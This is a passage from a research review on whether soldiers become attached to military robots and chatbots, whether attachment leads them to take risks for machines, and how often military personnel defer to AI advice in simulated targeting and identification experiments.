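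Cappuccio and colleagues put more weight on shared stress. They write that even highly qualified personnel can become psychologically close to robots after working with them for long periods under high stress, but they don't explain exactly why. Danger may bring soldiers closer to each other and also to the robot, because they see it as part of the team. You and Robert's result on team identification would support this explanation. If so, the whole squad should care about the robot, including people who have never driven it.

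Kolb's finding that soldiers who had often come under attack were more likely to name their robots is consistent with this explanation, but it is equally consistent with gratitude and with the long hours of driving and repair on a hard deployment. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare people within the same unit, such as the driver, the mechanic and a rifleman who had only walked behind the robot.

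### Systems that converse

Conversation is a strong humanlike cue, even when it comes from software with no body that can limp or need repair. Most evidence on whether people become attached to conversational software concerns civilians.

In early 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of ChatGPT. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined over 3 million real conversations and 4,076 survey replies. To protect privacy, they had a language model, rather than people, search the conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most showed any given cue rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

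*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other study, a randomised trial, in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use of the chatbot and emotional dependence, defined as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After the first week, average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

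People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial more dependent on it. However, the researchers didn't assign how long each person used it, so dependence may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Two results are surprising. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were less dependent than people who used text. Among heavy users, those who discussed non-personal topics were more dependent than those free to choose their topics. The second result suggests that limiting soldiers to work topics may not prevent dependence. But the non-personal topics were things like household budgeting and the history of technology, which are very different from choosing a target.

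The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, a force with 10,000 weekly users would have about 15 such people. The estimate would leave out milder attachment, perhaps including the melancholy that bomb technicians described.

Later studies suggest how dependence develops. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 users of AI companions in China. Those who found their companion more humanlike reported more dependence, but they were surveyed only once, so the dependence may have come before the perception. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users expressed dependence after confiding in a chatbot and receiving support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues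 that routine use can also lead to dependence, and treats the 28-day trial as the most direct evidence. The trial had no chatbot-free group, which weakens that argument.

These findings apply only partly to soldiers. Only 3.6% of Liu and colleagues' respondents used their companion mainly for study, work or finding information, while two-thirds used it mainly for role play, virtual romance or emotional support. A soldier who consults software about routes and threats has less occasion to confide in it. Deployment separates people from their families, which may make a chatbot more attractive, but it also surrounds most of them with comrades. The OpenAI and MIT studies measured well-being and dependence, but didn't test whether a dependent user follows bad advice.

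Distress over updates is the finding most likely to transfer to military systems. Some people in Phang and colleagues' survey, heavy users slightly more than others, reported distress when the model's voice or personality changed. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* complained that a companion no longer sent poems and flowers. An update could change a military system in the same way overnight, without enemy action, and *Ctrl+Alt+Grieve* proposes training troops for such losses.

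That essay is about military users but includes no observations of them. An essay by Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich, which is more about private life, also includes none. They imagine an applicant for a high-level security clearance who has fallen in love with a companion chatbot, and ask whether this makes the applicant a counterintelligence threat. Both essays identify plausible problems, but neither is evidence that service members are becoming attached to language models.

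### What designers and commanders can change

Designers decide how a robot moves and whether it has a face or a voice. Phillips and de Visser recommend adjusting such features separately, for instance by leaving out facial cues where people might otherwise take a robot for a moral decision-maker. A humanlike form may also make military robots easier to work with, so whether they should look human is a larger question. Designers can also make a machine's behaviour more predictable, which, according to the three-factor theory, should give its operator less reason to explain it in human terms. In conversational software, they can choose how personal the tone is and how much the software remembers about the user.

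Commanders decide how long an operator keeps the same robot and who repairs it. Rotating robots between operators would probably weaken any bond that comes from driving or maintaining a particular one. But operators would also know less about each machine's quirks, and they may take worse care of a robot that someone else will use next week.

Danger comes with the job, and it makes soldiers feel grateful and close to the robots that protect them. Nobody would want robots to save fewer lives to reduce that gratitude. These causes may well be enough on their own to produce attachment. The robots that American soldiers named and occasionally mourned in Iraq were plain, remote-controlled tracked machines, so designers would have had few humanlike features to remove.

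## Do attached operators take risks to protect a machine?

The evidence that attachment leads operators to take risks for a machine is thin. It consists mainly of one experiment in a simulation, several studies in which people imagined sacrificing a robot, and a second-hand story about a soldier who ran through gunfire. All of this evidence is also hard to interpret, because a bomb-disposal team has good reason to run some risk to keep its only robot, even if its members feel no attachment to it.

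### A personified robot in a simulation

Researchers from the US Air Force Academy and the University of South Australia ran the most direct test. Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) presented it in two conference papers, *He who hesitates is lost (...in thoughts over a robot)* in April and *Band of brothers and bolts* in October. They tested whether empathy for a suffering robot is a fleeting reaction or changes what people do next. Earlier researchers had measured participants at the end of a trial, so Wen and colleagues tracked participants' actions over time. They concluded that empathy can change behaviour enough to affect a person's ability to fulfil a mission, but called their results preliminary.

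A press release by the University of South Australia (2019) describes a study in which participants carried out a range of simulated tasks with either a personified or a non-personified robot. Teams with the personified robot were 12% less likely to put it at risk of destruction, a figure that journalists repeat. Mark Billinghurst, one of the researchers, said these participants also increased their own workload, were willing to take more "personal risks" and would stop before endangering the robot.

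This design has a large advantage over battlefield stories because it compares two groups. If the two robots were equally useful and equally hard to replace in the simulation, and participants were randomly assigned to them, then replacement value can't explain why one group was more protective. Both conditions are standard practice, but the release doesn't confirm either.

The release is also vague about the size of the effect. If teams with the plain robot endangered it on 50 occasions out of 100, "12 per cent less likely" could mean 44 occasions or 38, depending on whether the 12% is a proportion or percentage points. It gives no margin of error or number of participants. It mentions "two teams of participants", which presumably means two experimental groups. If there were only two teams, the whole difference could come from one team being more cautious than the other.

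The claim about harder work rests on a weaker comparison. Billinghurst said that participants who limited their use of the robot, or chose not to use it, achieved about as much overall as those who used it, and he credited their "self-sacrifice". But participants chose how much to use the robot, and skilled players may have needed it less and done well because of their skill. The similar achievement is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' warning about missions. Perhaps the tasks were easy enough for extra effort to make up for an idle robot, and performance would have suffered on a harder mission.

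The release also doesn't describe the participants as serving troops. It uses "participants" when describing what they did, and "soldiers" and "military personnel" when discussing what the results might mean. The headline of australiascience.tv's *Troops are putting themselves in harms way to protect robot mates* presents the participants as troops and the simulated danger as real. The Academy's involvement makes it plausible that some participants were cadets, but cadets at a screen don't have the experience of a technician working on a road in Iraq or face the same danger.

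"Personal risk" can't have meant a risk of injury either. It may have resembled the risk in another simulated mission, described in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Participants searched a series of sites and could send an armoured robot in first, which took about 15 seconds. Anyone who went in without the robot and met a threat lost 5 points of health. A player in such a game may skip the robot just to save time, and risks only a lower score. People who would take that risk to protect a robot might not risk injury to do so.

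The setting may change behaviour in other ways too. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compares people working with a robot in physical and virtual spaces. Those in the virtual setting described the robot as supportive, and one compared it to "your eyes and your feet". People who worked with it in a physical space talked more about strain and time pressure, and minimised the robot's autonomy. The effect that Wen and colleagues found could therefore be larger or smaller outdoors.

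Finally, personifying a robot is different from an operator becoming attached to it. The experiment induced empathy with humanlike cues and the prospect of harm, which may produce something closer to the pity of the colonel who stopped the mine-clearing test than to the bond behind Scooby-Doo's trip to the repair shop. The experiment is reasonable evidence that humanlike cues can make people more protective of a robot, but weaker evidence of how an operator would treat a plain robot after driving it for six months.

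### Imagined sacrifices

Other researchers have asked people to harm or give up a robot. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal asked participants to strike a simple robotic object and measured how long they hesitated. The researchers varied whether the object moved in a lifelike way and whether it came with a story. According to *Feeling with a robot*, which reviews this work, the results suggest that describing a robot in human terms can strengthen people's emotional response to it. However, people risk nothing by hesitating in a laboratory, and they may also pause because they don't want to break someone else's equipment.

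*The effect of conversation on altruism* describes an experiment by Riek and colleagues that came closer to the question of personal danger. Participants watched a film clip about a boy or one of four robots, which ranged from something like a Roomba vacuum cleaner to a humanlike android. Some clips showed the character being treated cruelly. The researchers then asked participants which robot they would save in an earthquake. People felt more empathy for the humanlike robots and said they would take greater risks to save them, though the experiment didn't require anyone to take a real risk.

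In the best-known study, published in *Social Cognition* in 2019, Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues gave participants a hypothetical dilemma in which a group of injured people would die unless the participant sacrificed one individual. That individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was plainly a machine. Some participants first read a neutral story about the individual, and others read one that gave it human qualities.

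Participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save injured people after reading a story that humanised it. According to LMU's press release, *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), many were ready to sacrifice the people instead, though the release doesn't give the share. Participants still sacrificed robots more readily than humans, according to a blog post about the study, The NESS's *Caring About Robots* (2019). In a second experiment, stories about a robot's feelings had a larger effect than stories about its ability to act on its own initiative.

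This is consistent with *Our Robots, Our Team*, which explains that people grant more moral rights to beings they think can feel, and more moral responsibility to beings they think can reason and plan. It adds that people usually credit robots with little capacity to feel. A list of successful missions painted on a PackBot records its achievements without suggesting that it can feel, so it might do little to make anyone spare the robot. One of Carpenter's technicians used the phrase "poor little fella", which is closer to the kind of description that mattered.

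Accounts of the study differ on whether a robot's looks also mattered. The NESS reports that people were less likely to sacrifice human-looking robots, whereas *Feeling with a robot* reports that the humanlike description had the same effect regardless of appearance. If the second account is right, designers can't prevent the effect just by making military robots look plain, because soldiers can make up their own stories about them.

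The dilemma's design makes its results look more alarming, because a participant who did nothing spared the robot and let the group die. Many people are reluctant to cause harm by their own action, even to save several lives, so some refusals may have had little to do with concern for the robot. That reluctance can't explain why the stories made a difference, however, because saving the group required action in every version.

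The dilemma also differs from the military problem because participants had never worked with the robot and weren't risking their own life or a friend's. Anyone who spared the robot was presumably making a moral judgment that would apply to any robot with the same story, whereas an attached operator cares about a particular machine. A technician might be certain that PackBots feel nothing and still want their own PackBot back.

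*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* reports two later experiments, with large online samples, that partly support this picture. They replicated an earlier finding that people are more inclined to think a robot can feel pain after seeing someone deliberately harm it. That could apply to a robot that the enemy has just blown up. But the researchers found no strong evidence that people thought it more wrong to harm a robot that detects and simulates emotions. The experiments didn't replicate Nijssen's dilemma, and this finding doesn't directly contradict hers, because the robot in her stories had feelings of its own rather than an ability to imitate them. The finding suggests that a display of emotion may not be enough to protect a robot.

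People may also protect a robot they don't like. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of responses to robot abuse, raises the possibility that people avoid a robot because it looks disturbingly close to human, yet feel obliged to protect it. If so, measuring how much soldiers like their robots would miss some protective behaviour.

Much of this research still measures people's opinions without testing what they would risk to act on them. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), for example, participants rated their agreement with the statement that it would be wrong to let a perfectly humanlike robot die "when it can be avoided". Someone can agree strongly and still leave the robot behind if saving it means crossing a road under fire.

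### The soldier who ran for his robot

The battlefield story that seems to fill this gap comes from Peter Singer, who wrote the book on robots and war. In May 2009 he told Live Science, for its article *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*, that an EOD soldier had run through machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. The article gives the distance as 164 feet, which is 50 metres converted to feet, so the original figure was probably a round estimate.

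The article doesn't name the soldier, give a date or place, or include his account of why he ran. The reporter introduced the story as a case in which a bond led a soldier to risk his life, but the article then reports only that he ran, how far, and under what fire. The Oklahoma Gazette later published a more sentimental version, in which Singer "had seen" soldiers grow attached to their robots and the soldier ran to fetch "his little buddy". The Live Science article describes Singer as recounting the incident, not as witnessing it.

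The same article reports that Iraqi insurgents were capturing robots for their own use, so a soldier might also have run out to keep a robot from the enemy. He might have been following an order, or have misjudged how accurate the gunfire was. He might also have been thinking about the next bomb, which someone would have to approach on foot if the robot was gone. EOD soldiers call that approach the "lonely walk" (McCullough, 2012, *Walking the 'lonely walk.' Who is EOD?*).

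If the story is accurate, one soldier took a serious risk to recover a robot. The story doesn't show that he was attached to it, or that his decision was a bad one. It also can't show how common such runs were, because journalists don't hear about the many soldiers who stayed where they were when recovering a disabled robot meant facing machine-gun fire.

### When a retrieval is worth the risk

An invented example shows how much risk a team could justify taking to recover a robot based on its replacement value alone. Suppose a team that loses its robot will wait 60 days for a new one. During that time, its members will have to approach 20 bombs on foot, with a 0.5% risk of death each time. Leaving the robot behind would therefore lead to 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 expected deaths, or about one death for every ten robots lost in these circumstances.

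The number of approaches is reasonable. In an article for Brookings, Singer wrote that a typical EOD team in Iraq dealt with about two devices a day. At that rate, a team would meet 120 devices in 60 days, so the example assumes the team walks up to one in six and deals with the rest another way. The 0.5% is a guess chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Now suppose that one soldier can run out and bring back the robot in working order, which would prevent 0.1 expected deaths. If the run carries a 2% risk of death, it adds only 0.02 expected deaths, and a commander with no attachment to the robot could reasonably approve it. Above a 10% risk, the run adds more expected deaths than it prevents, so at 15% the team should leave the robot.

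Attachment would raise that threshold. If losing this robot mattered to a soldier as much as a further 0.08 expected deaths, on top of its replacement value, he would run to save it at any risk of death below 18%.

| Risk of death in the run | Soldier who counts only replacement value | Attached soldier | Effect of attachment on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Goes | Goes | None |
| 15% | Stays | Goes | 0.05 more |
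| 25% | Stays | Stays | None |

Attachment changes the decision only when the risk is between 10% and 18%. Below 10%, both soldiers go, so an observer can't tell which one is attached. Above 18%, even the attached soldier gives up the robot, and he may look unsentimental.

This is why a retrieval on its own is weak evidence of attachment. If ten of 100 soldiers are attached in this way, and each soldier faces a risk equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 20%, then on average nine of the ten attached soldiers will retrieve the machine, and so will 45 of the other 90. Five of the nine would have done so without the attachment, so attachment accounts for only four of the 54 retrievals.

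An observer who knew that the risk was 15% would have better grounds to suspect attachment, but would still need to know what the soldier believed, because someone who thought the risk was 5% would make the same run without any affection for the robot. The observer would also need to know how long a replacement would take. If a new robot could arrive in six days instead of 60, the team would face two approaches on foot, and the threshold would fall from 10% to 1%, so the run at 2% that seemed sensible would be a mistake.

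The robot's condition matters just as much. A robot disabled by a bomb may be beyond repair, as Scooby-Doo was. If the repair shop has only a one-in-four chance of fixing it in time to be useful, retrieving it prevents 0.025 deaths on average, and the threshold drops to 2.5%.

The example also leaves out the option of waiting. If the shooting is likely to stop within an hour, a run at 8% risk is a poor choice even though it falls below the threshold, because the same run will soon be much safer. An operator's impatience here might come from attachment, but it might also come from worry that the enemy will reach the robot first.

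Operators are sometimes attached to machines with modest replacement value. The robot in the Taji funeral story was a MARCBOT, which cost about $19,000 and was not particularly difficult to replace, according to ISPR's *How humans bond with robot colleagues* (2018), a repost of a BBC report. If soldiers ran through gunfire to save a MARCBOT when they had a spare in the truck, replacement value would be a poor explanation. But the story describes soldiers mourning a robot that had already been destroyed, so it doesn't show whether they would have taken risks to save it.

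### Sergeant Battlebot or the private

Someone put a puzzle to Kolb at RAND in which a squad leader must send either Sergeant Battlebot or an unpopular private into a cave. It involves holding a robot back instead of rescuing it. The choice is fairly easy given the example's invented numbers, although it seems to set the robot's long replacement time against a human life.

In the worst case for the robot, the fighters are certain to destroy it, which again means 60 days without a robot and 0.1 expected deaths. Sending the private instead would mean 0.3 expected deaths if he had a 30% chance of dying in the cave, which seems a fair assumption for a mission described in the puzzle as very dangerous. The delay in getting a new robot would justify sending him only if his risk were below 10%.

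Attachment alone would reverse the decision only if the leader cared about Battlebot as much as about another 0.2 expected deaths, which is twice its replacement value. The risky retrieval required much less attachment. This difference fits with comments in Kolb's survey from soldiers who would readily let a robot be destroyed to save someone.

However, a leader could make the same bad choice without caring about the robot at all. If he valued the private's life at less than a third of another soldier's, sending the private would seem to him a loss of less than 0.1. The puzzle encourages this by describing the private as easy to replace, as though his death would only delay the squad by a day. The private has also endangered other squad members more than once, so a cold-blooded leader might even think they would be safer without him. Choosing the private may therefore reflect how the leader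 regards the private more than how he regards the robot.

Researchers could separate these motives by changing one detail at a time. They could give some squad leaders the original puzzle and others a version in which the robot arrived yesterday but works just as well and would take just as long to replace. If more leaders spared the robot that had been with the squad for six months, their history with it would be the likely reason. Another version could replace the disliked private with a popular one, to test how much hostility toward the disliked private affects the choice.

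Officers know that the military puts human life above equipment, so many would give the approved answer whatever they might do in the field. Records of losses would be harder to collect but more informative. Units could record how long each disabled robot had been in service, whether a spare was available, how dangerous the area was, and whether anyone went back for the robot. If teams took greater risks for old robots than for new ones of the same model, even when a spare was available and there was no danger of capture, attachment would be a much more likely explanation than it is for the soldier in Singer's story.

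## How often do soldiers defer to a machine's advice?

Deference is harder to observe than a soldier running out to save a robot, because an operator who agrees with the software presses the same button as one who gives way to it. Researchers have therefore studied it in experiments, and in most of these, military personnel defer to machines less than many critics of military AI expect. Army cadets in the United States accepted wrong advice from an algorithm less than half as often as young civilians did. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers. But all of these decisions were simulated, and some of the figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

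### How researchers measure deference

To measure deference, researchers usually ask participants for a judgment, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, then show them advice from software or a person and let them keep or change their answer. If participants saw the advice before answering, researchers could not tell whether they had followed it or reached the same conclusion on their own.

A high switching rate is automation bias only if the machine's advice is worse than the participant's own judgment. Suppose an operator working alone classifies 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 70 right. Software then classifies each one, and the operator switches to the software's answer whenever the two disagree. The table compares good software with software no better than a coin toss, assuming the software's mistakes are unrelated to the operator's.

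| | Software right 90% of the time | Software right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, all ending in a switch | 34 | 50 |
| Switches from wrong to right | 27 | 15 |
| Switches from right to wrong | 7 | 35 |
| Final score out of 100 | 90 | 50 |

In both cases the operator defers to the software at every disagreement, which gains 20 correct answers with the good software and loses 20 with the bad. This is automation bias only with the bad software. The operator makes seven commission errors even with the good software, so a handful of them doesn't prove bias. An operator who never switched answers would score 70 in both cases, which would be algorithm aversion with the good software and good sense with the bad.

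To find a bias, a researcher needs to know how accurate the advice is and how accurate people are without it. The researcher also needs to know what participants know about the advice, since they can't adjust to an error rate they have no way of discovering.

### Nine thousand people and some aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, applied this method to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They chose the general public partly because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and they saw no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from the public.

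Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback and no time limit, and then classified ten more, with 10 seconds for each easier one and 7 for each harder one. Every aircraft was partly hidden. After most first answers, a "team member" offered a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

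People switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They switched more often on a human's advice than on an AI's when the adviser had been tested extensively, but more often on the AI's when the adviser was still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that the chance of people changing their minds because of an AI's advice rose and then fell with experience. They measured experience by combining each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one score. The estimated chance was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with somewhat more experience and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They interpret this as novices being averse to algorithms, people with a little experience being biased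 towards them, and the most experienced relying on them about as much as they should.

The switching rates alone can't establish this, because the most experienced people switched even less than the novices. If 20% is too low, it isn't obvious why 16% should be about right. A separate analysis of whether the switches helped provides better support. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that corrected a mistake, rather than created one, rose with experience from around 50% to nearly 70%. But three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an experience index that could run to 1, so the results for highly experienced people are based on rather few participants.

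A bigger problem is that the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was no better than a coin toss for telling friend from enemy. The participants did little better during practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%. A person who is nearly guessing loses little by switching to another guess, and someone who hears that an algorithm has been extensively tested has good reason to listen to it. The rates of 20% and 25% therefore reflect how persuasive the advice was much more than how biased people were. People did respond sensibly to their own ability. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong later switched on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

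### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets volunteered through a compulsory course, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

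The team looked for automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516) and the civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, where this error was impossible. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the team estimates rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Both differences between the groups are unlikely to be due to chance.

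The cause of the difference is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis, a person's experience with AI did not predict these errors, which is some evidence against lessons about AI as the explanation. The groups also differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years before the cadets did.

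The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians. The advice was right only half the time, so the cadets had more reason to ignore it. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because practice scores didn't predict the errors in the adjusted analysis either.

More encouragingly, the cadets paid attention to how well their adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it hadn't, while the civilians switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. (The summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in the text, but in both sets of figures the cadets switched a little over half as often as the civilians.) An operator who considers the evidence for a machine's reliability is closer to calibrated trust than one who merely distrusts machines.

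Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that rejecting good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

These two figures are probably too high. The team says it analysed only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and an algorithm advised in 45% of them. That makes about 1,580 easier rounds with algorithmic advice, nearly the same as the 1,592 rounds analysed. Unless the analysis included some of the harder rounds, it seems to have counted rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. In that case, someone who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw the algorithm agree and kept the answer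 would count as averse to algorithms.

The civilians' results suggest the same thing. If the advice was right in half of the 1,592 rounds, they switched answers in about 18% of the rounds with wrong advice and only 10% of those with right advice. The lower rate for right advice makes sense if many people were right to begin with, because the advice then agreed with them and gave them no reason to switch.

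The finding that cadets showed less automation bias holds despite this problem. Their first answers were probably right more often, so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often, yet they switched to it less. However, the test could not detect omission errors, because participants could not change their answer when no advice arrived.

### Approving a strike and opening fire

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published *Black Box Warfare* (2026) online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting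 Processes*, left open whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because they worried about the software's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

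The result is evidence against the common fear that soldiers will believe a recommendation simply because a computer produced it, but it doesn't show that they approve the right strikes. Suppose personnel approved 80 of 100 proposed strikes when the information came from an analyst and 70 when it came from software, and only 50 of the strikes were lawful. They would be warier of the software but would still approve at least 20 unlawful strikes based on its information.

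A preference for human sources is not always algorithm aversion, since the software may be less reliable than the analysts. Extra caution about a strike that could kill many civilians may be good even if it comes from unfair suspicion of machines.

In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied software that only labels what is on the screen, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. In 2024 they asked trainee officers to imagine operating a remote-controlled gun, 500 metres from colleagues they had to protect. The trainees watched 12 video clips in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some and a camera or phone in others. They aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot, which their orders allowed only after a positive identification of hostile intent. The labels were correct in some clips, incorrect in others and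 absent in the rest. The team tested 54 trainees, then changed the clips and tested another 27.

The labels did not significantly affect the trainees' choices. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. They suggest that both ethical alarm and optimism about such software may be premature. The briefing had also covered the limits of AI-assisted recognition, so the trainees had some warning that a label might be wrong.

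The samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect, which would matter a great deal to people carrying cameras. If the researchers spread the labels evenly, the first 54 trainees made about 216 decisions with incorrect labels and 216 with none. If the trainees fired in 50% of the unlabelled clips, incorrect labels could have raised that rate to 58% without reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance. This simple calculation treats every decision as independent.

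### What officers say they trust

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) asked officers how much they trusted AI-enhanced military technology but did not test whether they would act on that trust. In October 2023, he surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios in which US forces used a new AI-enhanced technology in a war with a major rival. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision and the degree of human supervision. The officers rated their trust in working with it from 1 ("strongly distrust") to 5 ("strongly trust").

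They tended to trust the technology more when it was precise, when people supervised it and when it did nonlethal work such as collecting intelligence. They also trusted it more if it spared civilians, protected friendly forces, helped the mission and complied with international law. Trust fell sharply for machines that carried out strikes autonomously. One officer wanted any strike system with no human to hold accountable to be more than 95% accurate.

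Some of these answers seem to be about approval more than reliability. Lushenko defines trust as a belief that a new capability will perform as expected, but breaking international law doesn't make a machine less likely to perform as expected. An officer who gave an unlawful system a low score may have meant that nobody should use it, and might still believe its report about an enemy tank.

Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities. These cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when a system contributed a lot to the mission. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study were excited about AI, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the civilians tended to agree.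 These results may both be right, because a cadet can think that AI makes many mistakes and still accept some of them to win a battle.

Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) extends this work to AI for strategic decisions. Kahn and colleagues say the military respondents in this line of research trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how it should be used and overseen.

### Why the results differ

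The studies disagree partly because their tasks differed. The Australian trainees could see whether someone held a rifle, so a label added little. Advice is more useful for identifying a half-hidden aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But difficulty can't explain the Israeli results. Someone approving a strike usually can't check the intelligence firsthand, which should make advice more persuasive, yet the participants were warier of the software.

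Higher stakes may have made soldiers less willing to defer to a machine. The Israeli participants' preference for human sources was strongest when collateral damage was high, and the officers Lushenko studied were most suspicious of autonomous strikes. Lushenko also cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that the troops responsible for coordinating air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire, though drone operators disputed that finding.

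Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people rely on a system so that they will feel less guilt if things go wrong. If this were the main influence on deference, people should defer more as the possible harm grows. The Israeli experiments found no such pattern, but no lives depended on the participants' choices, so they had less guilt to avoid than officers approving real strikes.

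Time pressure could also increase deference, because checking advice takes time. Participants in the aircraft test had seconds to make their first identification, and Kahn and colleagues expected that the demand for speed on a modern battlefield might lead officers to delegate too much. But stress can also have the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

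The experiments were also short. Half of the West Point cadets finished in 12 minutes or less, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20 minutes. A soldier who uses the same system every day for months has time to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Advice that is wrong half the time is therefore unlikely to make people complacent, so the aircraft experiments may underestimate how much people defer to a system with a long record of success. Press accounts of very fast approvals in Gaza, which Kahn and colleagues think were probably mistaken, concern this kind of repeated use.

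Operators may also defer because their orders require it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a unit's procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error lies with the organisation, not the operator's judgment. Anyone who counts only accepted recommendations could easily mistake obedience for automation bias.

### What a bond might add

These studies offer little evidence about attachment. In the aircraft test, the adviser was a few lines of text that participants saw for a few minutes. Participants answered questions about their knowledge and use of AI and whether they found it exciting, dangerous or sinister, but not about whether they would miss a particular system. Lushenko measured trust in hypothetical technologies, and the Australian trainees answered questions about their training, combat experience and computer games. The abstract of the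 Israeli study lists personal predispositions, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen as influences on trust in AI, but not attachment.

The results are still a useful baseline because they show how people treat machines they have little reason to be fond of. If soldiers start out too wary of good software, a bond that made them follow its advice more often could improve their decisions.

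Researchers could adapt the three-step method to test whether attachment makes crews defer more. They could recruit crews who had used one decision-support system for six months, then give half of them advice from that system and the other half identical advice from a system that was new to them but had the same documented accuracy. If crews accepted more wrong advice from the familiar system, the researchers would still have to separate attachment from habit, for instance by asking each person beforehand how much they would mind losing the familiar system. Holbrook and colleagues have varied how humanlike an advising robot is, but a person can feel no attachment to a humanlike robot they have just met.

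## Does a humanlike or well-liked machine get more deference?

Humanlike features seem to make people defer to a machine only slightly more, if at all. Liking a machine may matter more, but mainly when people have just started to use it. Most of the evidence comes from people who had first encountered the machine minutes earlier, so it concerns first impressions more than attachment.

### Two explanations for deference

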